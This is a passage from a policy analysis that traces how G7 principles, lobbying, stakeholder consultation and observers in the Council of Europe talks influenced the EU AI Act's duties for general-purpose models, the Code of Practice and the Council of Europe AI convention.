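The record on that is mixed. The requirements were limited to high-risk systems, as most businesses wanted. But DIGITALEUROPE did not want binding requirements, at least in 2019, when Klöver and Fanta reported that it saw little need for stricter laws. In July 2020 DIGITALEUROPE summarised the group's last report as finding citizens "well protected from potential harm or discrimination". Nine months later the Commission proposed the AI Act and justified it partly by gaps in that protection.

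The Commission combined expert advice and stakeholder representation in the HLEG, but has separated them for the Act's enforcement. In *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), it announced a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and an Advisory Forum with seats for companies and civil society, both with two-year terms.

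## EU duties for general-purpose models and the G7 Hiroshima Process

The Commission's expert group finished its work before lawmakers wrote any rules for general-purpose models. The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by intended purpose, which left no obvious place for such models, and the Council and Parliament filled the gap between 2022 and December 2023. During the last seven months of that period, the G7, a group of seven large democracies in which the EU also takes part, was writing voluntary principles for the companies that develop these models. It called this work the Hiroshima Process and brought its draft to the IGF in Kyoto in October 2023.

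### The duties and their authors

Article 53 of the AI Act requires anyone who releases a general-purpose model in the EU to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

Article 55 adds four duties for developers of models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack.

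The Council wrote the first version of these duties in December 2022, days after ChatGPT came out. Once the Commission had worked out the details, the high-risk requirements would have applied to any general-purpose system that could be used for a high-risk purpose. Developers could have avoided the requirements by ruling out such uses in their instructions.

In June 2023, Parliament instead proposed duties for "foundation models" themselves. Developers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks, check their training data, test with independent experts, document the model and register it in an EU database. Makers of generative models would also have had to summarise the copyrighted material in their training data. The duties would have applied to foundation models of any size.

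The trilogue kept much of Parliament's list but applied the heaviest duties only to the largest models. This was one of the last issues the negotiators settled, according to *The Illusion of International Consensus* (2024), the law firm Arnold & Porter's advice to companies. Most of the duties had therefore been in writing for nearly three months when the G7 published its first list of principles, so they can't have originated in the Hiroshima Process.

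### Where the G7's principles came from

G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima Process in May 2023. That summer, OECD staff supported it by compiling a report on generative AI from the governments' input. On 7 September, the G7 digital ministers listed ten principles that a text for AI developers could include, such as investing in security and reporting a model's limitations (G7, 2023).

Most of that list came from eight voluntary commitments that seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, had made at the White House on 21 July. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) reproduces the commitments in an annex, and each has a counterpart among the ministers' ten principles. Some of the wording is the same, such as the call to report "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". The G7 added only risk-management plans and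 technical standards. In *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, Inflection AI, one of the seven companies, describes the code as building on the White House commitments.

### What the Kyoto session changed

The Internet Governance Forum devoted a two-hour session to the Hiroshima Process on 9 October 2023. According to the forum's transcript, *Opening Session* (2023), Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, said the process would use the occasion to incorporate a wide range of views, and the communications minister, Junji Suzuki, closed by promising to try to reflect them. Three of the eight panellists who commented worked for Google or Meta. None of the eight represented a civil society group, though the journalist Maria Ressa gave a keynote speech.

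The draft was nearly finished by the time the panel began. Suzuki's summary before the discussion already included the one principle missing from the September list, on the data that goes into AI systems. The ministers had announced in September that they would consider copyright and data protection. One panellist referred to technical standards as "point 10", their number in the draft the G7 later published. *G7 reaches basic agreement on generative AI development guidelines* (Asia News Network, 2023) reports that G7 officials reached basic agreement on an 11-item draft the same day, at an informal meeting on the sidelines of the IGF.

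Comments from Kyoto could still have affected the text between that draft and the final version of 30 October. The table compares the panel's main requests with the G7's *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems* (2023), which the Commission put out for consultation on 13 October, and the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*.

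| Request at Kyoto | Draft principles, 13 October | Final code, 30 October |
|---|---|---|
| Company commitments on internet access, skills and the gender gap (Doreen Bogdan-Martin, International Telecommunication Union) | Support for digital literacy | Adds education and training for students and workers, but nothing on access or gender |
| Self-assessment and independent monitoring (Jun Murai, Keio University) | Governments will propose monitoring tools | Adds encouragement of "self-assessment mechanisms" |
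| Open release of models (Nick Clegg, Meta) | – | – |
| Ways to detect AI-generated content (Clegg) | Already included | Kept, but only "where technically feasible" |
| A bigger role for countries outside the G7 (Brazil, Singapore) | Input from "other nations" | Adds review through "inclusive multistakeholder consultations" |

Training, self-assessment and the consultation clause are the only plausible traces of the session, and each could have come from elsewhere. The Commission ran a one-week survey on the draft from 13 October and offered self-assessment as one of the answers on monitoring, as the form filed by the consultancy EY (2023) shows. US agencies also asked for comments, according to Jones Day's *Draft Principles on Advanced Artificial Intelligence Signal Increased Efforts Toward Global Cooperation* (2023). The G7 published only its draft principles in advance, so a passage in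 the longer code may have been in an unpublished draft before the session.

The clearest changes after Kyoto weakened the text, and nobody on the panel had asked for them. The G7 removed the draft's instruction that organisations not develop or deploy systems that "violate human rights", and replaced the heading "data input controls and audits" with softer wording. The draft also said that developers "should commit" to safeguards for personal data and copyrighted material, but the final code only encourages these safeguards.

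The survey doesn't seem to have achieved more. Davies, in *Response to EC Consultation on Draft G7 Guiding Principles*, proposed adding a principle on involving affected communities in AI oversight, which the G7 did not adopt. Shrishak (2023), in *ICCL submission on G7 generative AI consultation*, objected more fundamentally, on behalf of an Irish civil liberties group, that people harmed by an AI system could not use the principles to complain to a regulator or go to court.

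### The G7 code and the Act, clause by clause

Habuka and Socol de la Osa link all 11 actions in the G7 code to articles of the AI Act. Many of those articles, such as Article 9 on risk management, date from the 2021 proposal, so their annex shows that the two texts are compatible but not that one shaped the other. A better test is to compare only the provisions that were still being negotiated in autumn 2023.

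| Duty in the Act | Parliament's text, June 2023 | G7 code, October 2023 | Likeliest source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Art. 53) | Required | Recommended | Parliament |
| Information for companies that build on the model (Art. 53) | Required | Reports that deployers can understand | Parliament |
| Copyright policy (Art. 53) | – | Safeguards encouraged | EU copyright law of 2019 |
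| Summary of training data (Art. 53) | Required for copyrighted material | – | Parliament |
| Evaluation and adversarial testing (Art. 55) | Testing with independent experts | Internal and external testing, such as red-teaming | Parliament for the duty |
| Reducing systemic risks (Art. 55) | Reducing foreseeable risks | Attention to seven listed risks | Parliament for the duty, G7 for the list of risks |
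| Reporting serious incidents (Art. 55) | – | Voluntary sharing of information | The Act's own rule for high-risk systems |
| Cybersecurity (Art. 55) | Required | Detailed measures | Parliament for the duty, G7 for the examples |
| Machine-readable marking of AI output (Art. 50) | – | Watermarks or similar, where feasible | Unclear, since the White House commitments also included it |

Officials gave contradictory accounts of whether the G7 text mattered. The Commission wrote in its survey form that the principles would "have no impact" on the AI Act or its negotiation. But *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct*, written in spring 2024 at the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act called some sections of it "directly inspired" by the code. The Japanese government, which had led the Hiroshima Process, funded that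 report. The Commission was making a prediction before the G7 had finished, and it had an interest in reassuring people that the process wouldn't dilute the law. Neither account is strong evidence without a comparison of the texts.

The wording settles the question in favour of the parliamentarians. Recital 110 of the Act explains "systemic risks" with a list that it attributes to "international approaches", and all seven of the G7's risks appear there in the same order. They include a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community", a strange phrase that two drafters are unlikely to have written independently. Recital 110 even repeats a slip in the G7 text, which dropped the comma after "design" from the White House commitments' phrase about weapons "development, design, acquisition, or use".

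Recital 115, on cybersecurity, also follows the G7 code closely. It repeats the code's advice to secure model weights, algorithms, servers and datasets through "operational security measures for information security", and the code's closing words about "the relevant circumstances and the risks involved".

These passages are clear evidence that the EU drew on the G7 code, but the IGF had no visible part in them. The list of risks was not in the draft that the G7 published after Kyoto. Five of its seven items come from the White House commitments, which the US government had negotiated with the companies. The EU may have supplied the other two, on threats to democratic values and on chain reactions, and then borrowed them back, since the Commission helped to write the G7 text while it was also taking part in the trilogue.

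Recitals don't create duties, so recital 110's legal effect is indirect. Even without it, Article 55 would have required developers to reduce systemic risks, but regulators would have had less guidance on which risks to look for. They might not have looked for self-replicating models, for example.

The Council of Europe's negotiators also took the G7's principles and code "into account", according to the convention's Explanatory Report. The Council of Europe lists them there among seven instruments without linking them to any article, which is much weaker evidence of influence than its explicit credit to the OECD for the definition of an AI system.

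### Lobbying and the three governments

Model developers had far more contact with lawmakers than any forum did. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks lobbying in Brussels, reported in November 2023 that senior Commission officials had held 97 meetings on AI that year, 84 with industry, 12 with civil society and one with researchers. Corporate interests accounted for 66% of the AI meetings that members of the European Parliament declared, up from 56% in 2019–2022. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German group, had also calculated that the digital industry was spending €113 million a year lobbying the EU on all subjects, up from €97 million in 2021.

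The Commission met industry seven times as often as civil society, but this access did not guarantee industry the result it wanted. The Commission still defended binding duties for large models in the final talks.

OpenAI's lobbying is the best documented. *Time* magazine obtained a paper that the company had sent to Commission and Council officials in September 2022, arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. The Council's position three months later still applied high-risk requirements to some general-purpose systems. Parliament's text of June 2023 matched OpenAI's position by not treating such models as inherently high-risk, but it imposed separate duties that the company had not asked for. Lobbying may have influenced the choice of category, but it didn't prevent regulation.

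The most serious threat to the duties came from governments. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for foundation models and proposing "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", initially without penalties. France and Germany each had a company to protect. The Paris start-up Mistral had a former French digital minister, Cédric O, among its advisers, and the German government hoped Aleph Alpha would produce a domestic model. The three governments suggested that the codes could follow the G7's Hiroshima principles. The G7 had presented these voluntary principles as a complement to law, and the European Commission's *Commission welcomes G7 leaders' agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023) described them as complementing the "legally binding rules" that the EU was finalising. The three governments were now using them to argue for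 replacing part of those rules.

Parliament refused to give up the duties, and the Commission proposed a compromise built on two tiers and codes of practice. The December agreement gave each side something:

- Parliament kept binding duties, and the Commission can fine companies that break them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.
- The three governments got a code as the main way of showing compliance. Most models escaped the duties on risk, because few had reached the 10^25 threshold.
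- Developers who publish their models under open licences escaped the documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk. This suited Mistral and Meta, and Parliament's June text had no such exception for foundation models.

This bargaining explains who has to do what far better than the Hiroshima Process does. The Act would probably contain the same eight duties without the G7, though its recitals would differ. But many more models would have had to undergo risk assessment and testing if companies and the three governments had not applied pressure.

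### The Code of Practice

Under Article 56, the Commission's AI Office must help draw up codes of practice "taking into account international approaches". CSIS cites this provision as an example of the G7's influence. The parliamentarians it interviewed also hoped that companies following a more developed G7 code would automatically count as complying with the EU's code. That didn't happen, but the G7 code did gain its own reporting system. By April 2025 the OECD had published reports from 20 organisations on how they applied the G7 code, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #30 High Level Review of AI Governance Including the Discussion* (2025).

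The EU drafted its code of practice through a new process that was much closer to a multistakeholder forum than the trilogue had been. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code over 11 months, and more than 1,000 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments commented on successive versions, according to *From Code to Compliance*, a study by the Berlin think tank interface. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, was one of the chairs responsible for the safety and security chapter, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. The final version, published on 10 July 2025, also has chapters on transparency and copyright.

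The Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can rely on it to show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55. According to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, the Code has a similar effect to a "presumption of conformity", which only official technical standards can give. AI Frontiers uses that term less exactly, for the Code itself. Anyone who changed the Code therefore came close to changing what the law means in practice.

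The clearest change between drafts concerned discrimination. The second draft, from December 2024, required every developer of the largest models to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of optional risks. The chairs said they had focused on "streamlining the structure of the Code", according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission to protest that making assessment of such risks voluntary was dangerous and undemocratic.

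The final Code partly restored the role of fundamental rights. Developers must consider risks to these rights when they list possible systemic risks, but the only four risks they must always assess are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Objections after the third draft probably led to this change. It is harder to say whose objections mattered, because the parliamentarians had political weight that ordinary participants lacked.

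In *The AIA Code of Practice* (2024), the technology industry association CCIA asked for the Code to start from developers' experience and to avoid endorsing particular commercial products. The third draft largely fit the first request. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the draft's safety measures with documents that AI companies had already published. For most measures, it found relevant passages from at least five companies. This overlap could mean that the experts copied good practice or that they avoided asking for more than the companies already did.

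Several groups complained that taking part had achieved little. In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported that model developers could attend dedicated workshops with the chairs, while other participants could mostly only submit questions online and vote for one another's questions. That July, a coalition of authors', publishers' and musicians' organisations said the final texts did not address the core concerns they had raised throughout the process. Meta, which had access to the workshops, refused to sign the Code, arguing that it went beyond the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed, and xAI accepted only the safety chapter.

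The rights-holders wanted obligations that the chairs left out, whereas Meta objected to obligations that applied to it only if it signed, so complaints from both sides don't prove that the Code was balanced. Participants could influence how developers carry out a duty, but they could not add one to Article 53 or 55.

### Serious incidents and the OECD's reporting framework

One of the Article 55 duties is to report serious incidents. In February 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework for AI incidents, with 29 items of information, seven of them compulsory for anyone who uses the framework. An expert group from governments, companies, universities and civil society helped prepare it.

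In September 2025 the Commission published draft guidelines on serious incidents involving high-risk systems, which fall under Article 73 of the Act. It named the OECD's framework and incident database as international initiatives that the guidelines should align with. This is direct evidence that the drafters knew the OECD's work and wanted reports to be compatible with it, but not that the OECD changed what companies must report or when. Article 73 sets deadlines of two to 15 days, which lawmakers had settled about a year before the OECD's framework came out.

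The OECD probably borrowed from the EU in defining an incident. Its May 2024 definition includes "disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure". The Commission's 2021 proposal had used the same words, preceded by "serious and irreversible".

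## Observers in the negotiation of the Council of Europe convention

The 68 observers from civil society, academia and industry in CAI could comment on the draft treaty but had no vote. Five versions of the treaty, from June 2022 to May 2024, are now public, and on the most contested questions the text moved away from what observers had asked for.

### The consultation of 2021

According to Hoxtell, CAHAI, the preparatory committee, admitted non-state participants to its working groups as well as its meetings. In spring 2021 it also asked a wider public what a legal framework should contain. Hoxtell reports over 200 participants in one place and 260 responses in another, and both figures can be right.

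Most respondents supported a binding instrument but disagreed about whether it should regulate companies directly and how strong the monitoring should be. A smaller number, mainly from companies and technical communities, worried that rigid rules would stifle innovation or fail to keep up with the technology. Others preferred to regulate sector by sector, or thought voluntary self-regulation could replace binding rules.

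The consultation can't explain why the Council of Europe chose a binding treaty, because CAHAI had already argued for one the previous December, though respondents' support may have helped that proposal. The Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2022) records that CAI unanimously recommended a legally binding instrument at its first meeting, in Rome in April 2022. The disagreement over companies lasted until the final days of negotiation in March 2024.

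It is debatable how much of CAHAI's work reached the treaty. Hoxtell treats CAHAI's December 2021 outline as the source of the convention's building blocks. But Türkiye's government complained in the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that the first draft treaty addressed the issues "from a very high-level perspective", although CAHAI had already debated them in detail.

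### From an open first round to closed drafting

Organisations without observer status had to apply to attend the negotiations in Strasbourg, and the member states had to approve them by consensus, whereas any organisation can attend the IGF. According to the Council of Europe's (2022) agenda for the September plenary, candidates had a closed hearing before the heads of the member states' delegations. Hoxtell thinks the approval rule probably limited the number of civil society and business participants.

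In Rome the committee had decided to ensure "an inclusive and transparent approach to the negotiations", and it largely did so in the first round. The chair, Thomas Schneider of Switzerland, prepared the first text, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The draft was restricted, but all participants in the September plenary had received it, according to the Council of Europe's (2022) report of the meeting.

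Twenty-four governments and organisations sent comments: eight governments, eight Council of Europe bodies or networks that work with it, two companies (IBM and Microsoft), and six civil society or professional groups, such as AlgorithmWatch and the International Commission of Jurists. AlgorithmWatch's comments ran to about ten pages and Japan's to less than one. For a few months, non-state observers were more active in writing than most European governments. Malta and Sweden were the only EU members to comment. The Commission had written to EU governments in August telling them to stop engaging in the negotiations, according to a Euractiv report cited in Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

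Some of these comments plainly changed the text:

- Sweden asked why providers should have to apply "all necessary" preventive measures instead of "sufficient" ones. The next version, the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), had "sufficient", and the Explanatory Report still uses that word.
- The Council of Europe's committee on democracy and governance wrote that democracy assumes citizens have agency, the "capacity to form an opinion and act on it", and influence over decisions made on their behalf. The Explanatory Report repeats both definitions almost word for word.
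- The same committee and a network of national human rights institutions wanted fair access to public debate to be protected everywhere, not only where AI posed significant risks. The revised draft gave it a general article.

Written comments could therefore influence the treaty's wording. But Sweden is a government, the democracy committee is made up of government officials, and the human rights institutions are public bodies. A similar match between a campaign group's phrase and the final text would be the best evidence that observers had influence. Hoxtell credits civil society with several gains but doesn't identify such a match.

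In January 2023, the United States asked for the convention to be drafted in a group that only potential signatories could attend. According to a Euractiv report quoted by Statewatch, the aim was "to avoid countries' positions becoming public". Euractiv's anonymous sources said that the committee never formally decided on the request, but that the secretariat, under American pressure, recorded it in the minutes as a decision. Observers could still attend the plenary but could no longer follow the drafting.

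Officials told Hoxtell that observers were excluded from the drafting because a states-only group would work faster, delegates would speak more candidly, and positions had been leaking. The leaks continued after the observers had left the drafting. Statewatch published the restricted zero draft and the comments about a week after Euractiv reported the closure. In March 2024 the journalist Luca Bertuzzi obtained and published an unofficial draft, according to *Council of Europe* (2024), a page from CADE, a project that supports civil society in digital policy. Either some governments were leaking too, or excluding observers from the drafting wasn't enough to stop the leaks.

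The argument from speed is also weak, because the long delays came from the EU, which first held up the talks until the Commission had its mandate. In 2023 the committee cancelled a September plenary that was meant to endorse the final text, and moved the timetable to match the AI Act's, according to Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk* (2023). Candour is the hardest of the three reasons to dismiss. Negotiators find it easier to make concessions in private, and the EU closes its own trilogues to outsiders for the same reason.

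The Commission's position is less clear. Hoxtell reports, from interviews with a Commission official and a civil society representative, that the Commission first favoured open drafting and relented when some EU governments sided with the United States and the United Kingdom. But in October 2022, three months before the closure, campaigners were already objecting to an EU suggestion to "substantially revise the communications and consultation process", as shown in the *Civil Society Statement on the Council of Europe Treaty on AI* (2022) from the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a US-based observer. The EU may only have wanted more time, but the Commission's support for open drafting was probably weaker than its official remembered in 2025.

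Observers said in a joint letter of 4 July that they "deeply regret" their exclusion from the drafting group. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) published the letter in *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023). Hoxtell considers the exclusion contrary to CAI's terms of reference, which required meaningful participation by civil society.

The drafting group's papers were classified, so an observer organisation couldn't ask its own members what they thought of them, a business representative told Hoxtell. CAI did circulate drafts to observers for comment, but gave them little time to respond. One plenary ended on 13 January 2023, according to the International Chamber of Commerce's *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Less than three weeks later, the next plenary, on 1–3 February, was to discuss the drafting group's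 changes to several parts of the treaty, according to the EEAS. Civil society groups often repeated their written comments aloud in plenary to make sure that somebody had registered them. The human rights group Global Partners Digital, also an observer, commented publicly that spring in *First thoughts on the revised zero draft* (2023), which it said was "based solely on public documents".

### Hoxtell's seven interviews

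Hoxtell's account of the negotiation is the fullest, and was written for ENSURED, a research project on EU support for global governance. It draws on official documents, press reports and seven interviews from July and August 2025, more than a year after the talks ended. The interviewees were two members of CAI's Bureau (the elected group that steers the committee), one government participant, one Commission official, one civil society representative, one business representative and one AI expert.

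The main finding, that the Commission and the United States dominated, is well supported. Hoxtell attributes it to the interviews generally rather than to one or two people, and it is consistent with the final text. The finding that civil society won some wording has less evidence behind it. Hoxtell names three gains: the duty to assess risks in Article 16, a human rights clause in the national security exemption, and language on the environment in the Explanatory Report. The civil society representative is a source for all three. A Commission official supports part of the environmental claim, and the government participant said more generally that civil society had affected negotiating positions and some of the language.

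Both witnesses had reasons to say that observers mattered. An organisation that spent two years in Strasbourg needs to show results, and a government that helped to close the drafting group benefits if people believe that observers mattered anyway. Their agreement still carries some weight because they come from opposite sides. The drafts are better evidence because nobody wrote them to defend a reputation.

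| Version | Private companies | National security | Risk assessment | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Covered like public bodies | Only national defence excluded | States adopt a method based on an appendix to the treaty | Need to protect it is among the principles |
| January 2023 | Covered | Only national defence excluded | States give "effective guidance" | Own article, together with public health |
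| July 2023 | Covered, though no longer named | Not excluded, but existing legal exceptions apply to the principles | States take measures to assess and reduce risks | Part of risk assessment |
| December 2023 | Three competing options | Four competing options for an exemption; defence excluded | Same as July, all in disputed brackets | Own article again, with "and the environment" in brackets |
| Final, May 2024 | Each state chooses how to deal with them | Exempt, with a human rights clause; defence excluded | States adopt or maintain measures | Preamble and Explanatory Report |

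### Private companies

Observers wanted the treaty to apply equally to companies and public bodies. At first they only had to defend the existing text, because Article 4 of the zero draft applied "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors", and the revised draft kept that rule. Statewatch incorrectly described the zero draft as covering only the public sector.

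The United States would accept binding rules only for government use of AI, including use by contractors. This was because Congress hadn't decided how to regulate AI, and the Biden administration could act only within existing law, which let it set terms for federal agencies and their suppliers. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom backed the US position. The European Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies unless a state opted out, while the United States wanted it to exclude them unless a state opted in.

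The draft of 18 December 2023 reflected the dispute in three versions of Article 3. Option A covered everybody. Option B applied the treaty to public authorities and committed states only to "appropriate steps" on private entities. Option C covered everybody in principle but let states deal with companies' risks "progressively". The final Article 3 keeps Option B's division between public and private and includes a duty to address risks from companies that resembles Option C.

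Hoxtell considers this an American victory in which the Commission won one concession, a requirement that every state declare how it will handle the private sector. The requirement is loose because, according to the Explanatory Report, a state can meet it through voluntary measures, without new legislation, and can change its declaration at any time. The drafters expect states' approaches "to develop over time".

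Companies got roughly what they wanted without using their observer seats much. Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Telefónica and the International Chamber of Commerce all took part, but Hoxtell's interviewees said the companies held back because they saw early on that the treaty would contain broad principles for governments to interpret. Their attendance dropped after the July 2023 draft, although that draft still formally covered them. They seem to have judged that the principles were harmless, or that the US government would protect them.

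On 24 January 2024, SIIA, an American software industry association, wrote to the US secretary of state to argue against any binding standards for private industry. In its *Council of Europe AI Treaty Letter* (2024), SIIA warned against giving up American regulatory authority to "an unelected European body". By contrast, members of Congress asked that the US delegation promote provisions in line with the White House's own priorities. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, cited Euractiv's report on the exclusion of NGOs. Both letters were sent outside the observer channel to try to change the position of the US delegation, the only one that could walk away.

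Campaigners also went public with an open letter, which CAIDP organised and hundreds of AI experts signed in January 2024, according to CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption*. The letter may have made it more embarrassing to exclude companies from the treaty completely. Global Partners Digital's *The world's first treaty on AI* (2024) called the result "undoubtedly better than a full exclusion", though still unsatisfactory.

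The Commission's resistance is enough to explain why companies weren't excluded altogether. The Commission had its own reason to resist, since the AI Act already covered both public and private actors. This article of the convention would very likely read the same if no observers had taken part.

### The national security exemption

In the July 2023 letter, observers asked for a treaty without blanket exemptions for national defence or national security. American officials, unusual allies for the observers, also wanted the treaty to cover national security, because any country may apply to join and they didn't want governments with poor human rights records to sign up while exempting their security services. The Commission couldn't agree because EU governments had insisted on excluding national security from the AI Act and gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the convention. The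 observers and the United States did not get what they wanted on national security.

The first two drafts excluded only national defence. In September 2022 Japan had asked how "national defense" differed from the broader "national security". The July 2023 draft, dated three days after the observers' letter, had no exclusion for either in its article on scope, but this was almost certainly not a success for the observers. The chair had prepared that draft from a first reading that was already over, and it let states keep any exceptions for security and defence that existing law allowed. By December the defence exclusion was back, and national security was excluded too.

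Hoxtell claims that observers improved the wording of the exemption. The final text exempts activities on the understanding that they comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. Observers could have influenced this wording, since nearly the same words first appeared in the December 2023 draft, five months after the letter.

The clause credited to civil society became weaker between December and March. In three of the four December options, a state could use the security exemption only "if" its activities complied with international law. The final version records compliance as an understanding, which sounds more like an expectation than a condition. Three of the options also limited the exemption to "essential" security interests, but the final version omits that word.

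The position of the United States explains the clause equally well. Its officials had argued that states which respect human rights shouldn't use national security as an excuse, and a reference to human rights law is the natural compromise between that position and the EU's. All four December options contained such a reference, so by then no faction openly opposed it. Observers may have suggested the idea or strengthened the American case, but the evidence doesn't separate their influence from that of a powerful government that wanted the same thing.

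The clause also adds little to states' existing obligations. As the Explanatory Report points out, treaties such as the European Convention on Human Rights already apply to national security. The report is more useful to observers in setting the exemption's limits. It keeps ordinary law enforcement within the treaty, along with dual-use systems when they serve other purposes. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations*, a summary of a Euractiv article, nevertheless described the treaty's carve-outs for security, defence and law enforcement as much broader than the AI Act's.

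### Risk and impact assessment

In Hoxtell's account, Article 16 is the most important gain because it requires states to adopt or maintain measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The observers' letter had asked for mandatory, public assessments of systems that public bodies use or that otherwise present a high risk.

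Observers can't have introduced the idea of a risk assessment method in CAI, however, because it was in the chair's first draft, before any of them had commented. Article 11 of this "zero draft" required states to adopt a method for assessing risks, based on a model in an appendix that was still "under development". Türkiye assumed that this model was HUDERIA, an assessment method that CAHAI had worked on. The Council of Europe developed HUDERIA with the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre. If non-state participants influenced Article 16, they most likely did so before 2022, while they could still join the working groups.

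Governments then cut the duty back. Sweden had asked whether anyone had studied the administrative burden, and Japan had listed the article among provisions that were "too ambitious". The January 2023 version dropped the appendix and required states only to give companies and other users "effective guidance" on assessing risks.

By July the text had moved back towards the observers' position, and states again had to "take measures" themselves. This is the best candidate for observer influence inside CAI. It happened between January and July 2023, when observers were attending plenaries and campaigning for a stronger treaty. But those were also the first months in which the Commission negotiated with a full mandate. It was finishing an AI Act built around risk management and wanted the convention to match it. The July letter came too late to affect a draft dated 7 July. Hoxtell's interviewee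 may well be right that civil society helped, but the Commission alone could have produced the same result.

The July draft would have required the publication of information about assessments "where appropriate", but that requirement isn't in the treaty. The Explanatory Report says only that documentation "may include public reporting". States may also limit operational-level assessments to categories of AI system that they define in advance. HUDERIA came out in November 2024 as a voluntary tool.

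Observers lost more ground on bans, for which they had wanted clear criteria. The zero draft prohibited social scoring for access to essential services and the use of biometrics by public authorities to identify people or infer their emotions. Malta objected that social scoring was out of place in a law about technology, and Sweden asked why the chair had picked these examples. By January 2023 the draft only required states to make a ban or moratorium possible. Under the final Article 16 they have to assess whether one is needed, and each state decides for itself which uses are incompatible with human rights. Global Partners Digital pointed out that the EU will therefore ban some systems, such as those for social scoring, that other parties may allow.

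### The environment

Protection of the environment moved in and out of the treaty more often than anything else. The zero draft put it among the principles. The January 2023 draft had a separate article on public health and the environment. The chair removed that article in July, leaving a phrase in the article on risk assessment. In December the separate article returned, with brackets around "and the environment" to show that governments still disagreed about those words. By March the whole article was gone, including "health", which nobody had bracketed. Digital Watch reported that the provisions disappeared after a deadlock.

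The Explanatory Report now states that risk assessments "can, where appropriate", take account of the need to preserve a healthy and sustainable environment. Hoxtell lists this as a civil society gain, and the interviews give that claim reasonable support. The civil society representative and the Commission official both recalled that the EU had openly backed observers' calls for such language. This is one of the few points where two interviewees from different sides describe the same exchange.

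Global Partners Digital, which also attended the negotiations, counted the environment as a loss because the treaty has no article on it. The two verdicts use different baselines. Observers gained a sentence compared with a treaty that doesn't mention environmental assessment at all, but compared with the December draft, they lost an article that would have bound states and received only an optional remark in the non-binding commentary. The second comparison matters more for a study of binding rules. It also suggests that negotiators couldn't agree on the article and put the sentence in the commentary instead, as they often do.

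### What observer status was worth

In the Explanatory Report, the Council of Europe describes the observers as "participating in the negotiations together with States". That is accurate for the plenaries but misleading for the drafting group, where governments wrote most of the text after January 2023. Civil society's complaint that it was excluded "from the process", as Statewatch put it, is overstated, because observers saw drafts, spoke in plenary and could answer governments directly. According to Hoxtell, EU representatives responded to observers' comments and explained the Commission's position.

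The United States, Canada and Japan were also formally observers. They are not members of the Council of Europe and could not vote, but they could sign the treaty, and other governments wanted their signatures badly enough to rewrite Article 3. Several EU countries, including Germany and France, preferred a looser text with many parties to a strict one with few. Organisations such as AlgorithmWatch had nothing comparable to withhold. They could threaten to criticise the result, but governments expected that anyway.

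The lack of a vote therefore explains little about why campaigners had so little influence. Observer status helped them when a government already leaned their way and could use an argument or a sentence from them, as the EU did on the environment. It helped much less when two large delegations had fixed positions. If CAI had admitted no non-state observers, the rules on companies would almost certainly be the same, and the duty to assess risks probably would be too. The human rights clause on national security might be a little weaker, and the Explanatory Report would probably lack its remark on the environment.

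This estimate could be too low. Observers may have stopped proposals that never reached a published draft, but the drafting group's papers, which would show this, were classified. The government participant who told Hoxtell that civil society had affected negotiating positions may have had such cases in mind. Still, the published drafts show that observers didn't prevent the changes they opposed most, which limits how large their effect can have been.

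Governments also loosened the treaty's rules on companies to get an American signature, and they may gain nothing more from it. The United States signed in September 2024, but Hoxtell thinks it is highly unlikely to ratify under President Trump. The looser rules will stay in the treaty whether or not it ratifies.

Once the convention enters into force, a Conference of the Parties will review how states apply it and can recommend interpretations or consider amendments. Hoxtell expected CAI's existing observers to keep their status in its successor committee. The parties will write the conference's rules of procedure, so the states that ratify first will decide how much access observers have and how much they can speak.

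## AI sessions at the IGF and EuroDIG set against the drafting of the two texts

Non-state organisations needed the member states' approval to sit in on the treaty talks in Strasbourg. Anyone could attend the IGF or EuroDIG, where people discussed many of the same questions, often with the same officials speaking. Thomas Schneider, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the CAI, is also president of the association behind EuroDIG. Any direct influence of either forum on a binding text would have come through him.

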